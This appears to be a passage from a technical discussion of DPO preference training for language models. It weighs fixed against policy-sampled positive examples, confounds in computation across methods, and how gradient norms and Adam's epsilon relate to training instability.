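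Answer quality is the most obvious complication in comparing fixed and policy-sampled positives. The policy's new answers may be better or worse than the stored ones, and the judge may prefer them for their length. Matching the two sets by reward score would help, but answers with equal scores can still differ in safety or accuracy. The policy's answers also tend to be less varied than answers collected from many models, which seems to be a disadvantage early in training.

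The methods compared also seldom use equal computation. Online training must generate and label new responses, while a fixed-data run could use the same resources for more prompts or a larger judge. OPA-DPO adds supervised fine-tuning before DPO, and Temporal Self-Rewarding runs DPO twice in each round, so the source of the positives alone cannot explain their gains over simpler training.

The D2O ablation comes closer to the missing comparison because it changes only the positives, but most of the positives were old in both versions.

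The main results of these studies do not include gradient norms or the weights of individual pairs. A higher final score cannot show whether new samples prevented saturation, made the two responses more different, or supplied better answers. Positive log-probabilities can show likelihood displacement, and the average DPO loss puts an upper bound on the average weight, but neither measures the direction term.

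A small gradient norm would also not show that the policy had stopped changing. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO training often diverged suddenly, and that raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less common. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by its recent typical size plus epsilon. If all gradients shrink a thousandfold and epsilon is very small, the updates stay about the same size but may consist mostly of noise. The researchers suggest this may cause the instability. A vanishing gradient might therefore make a policy drift, and only a record of the actual parameter updates would show whether it had.
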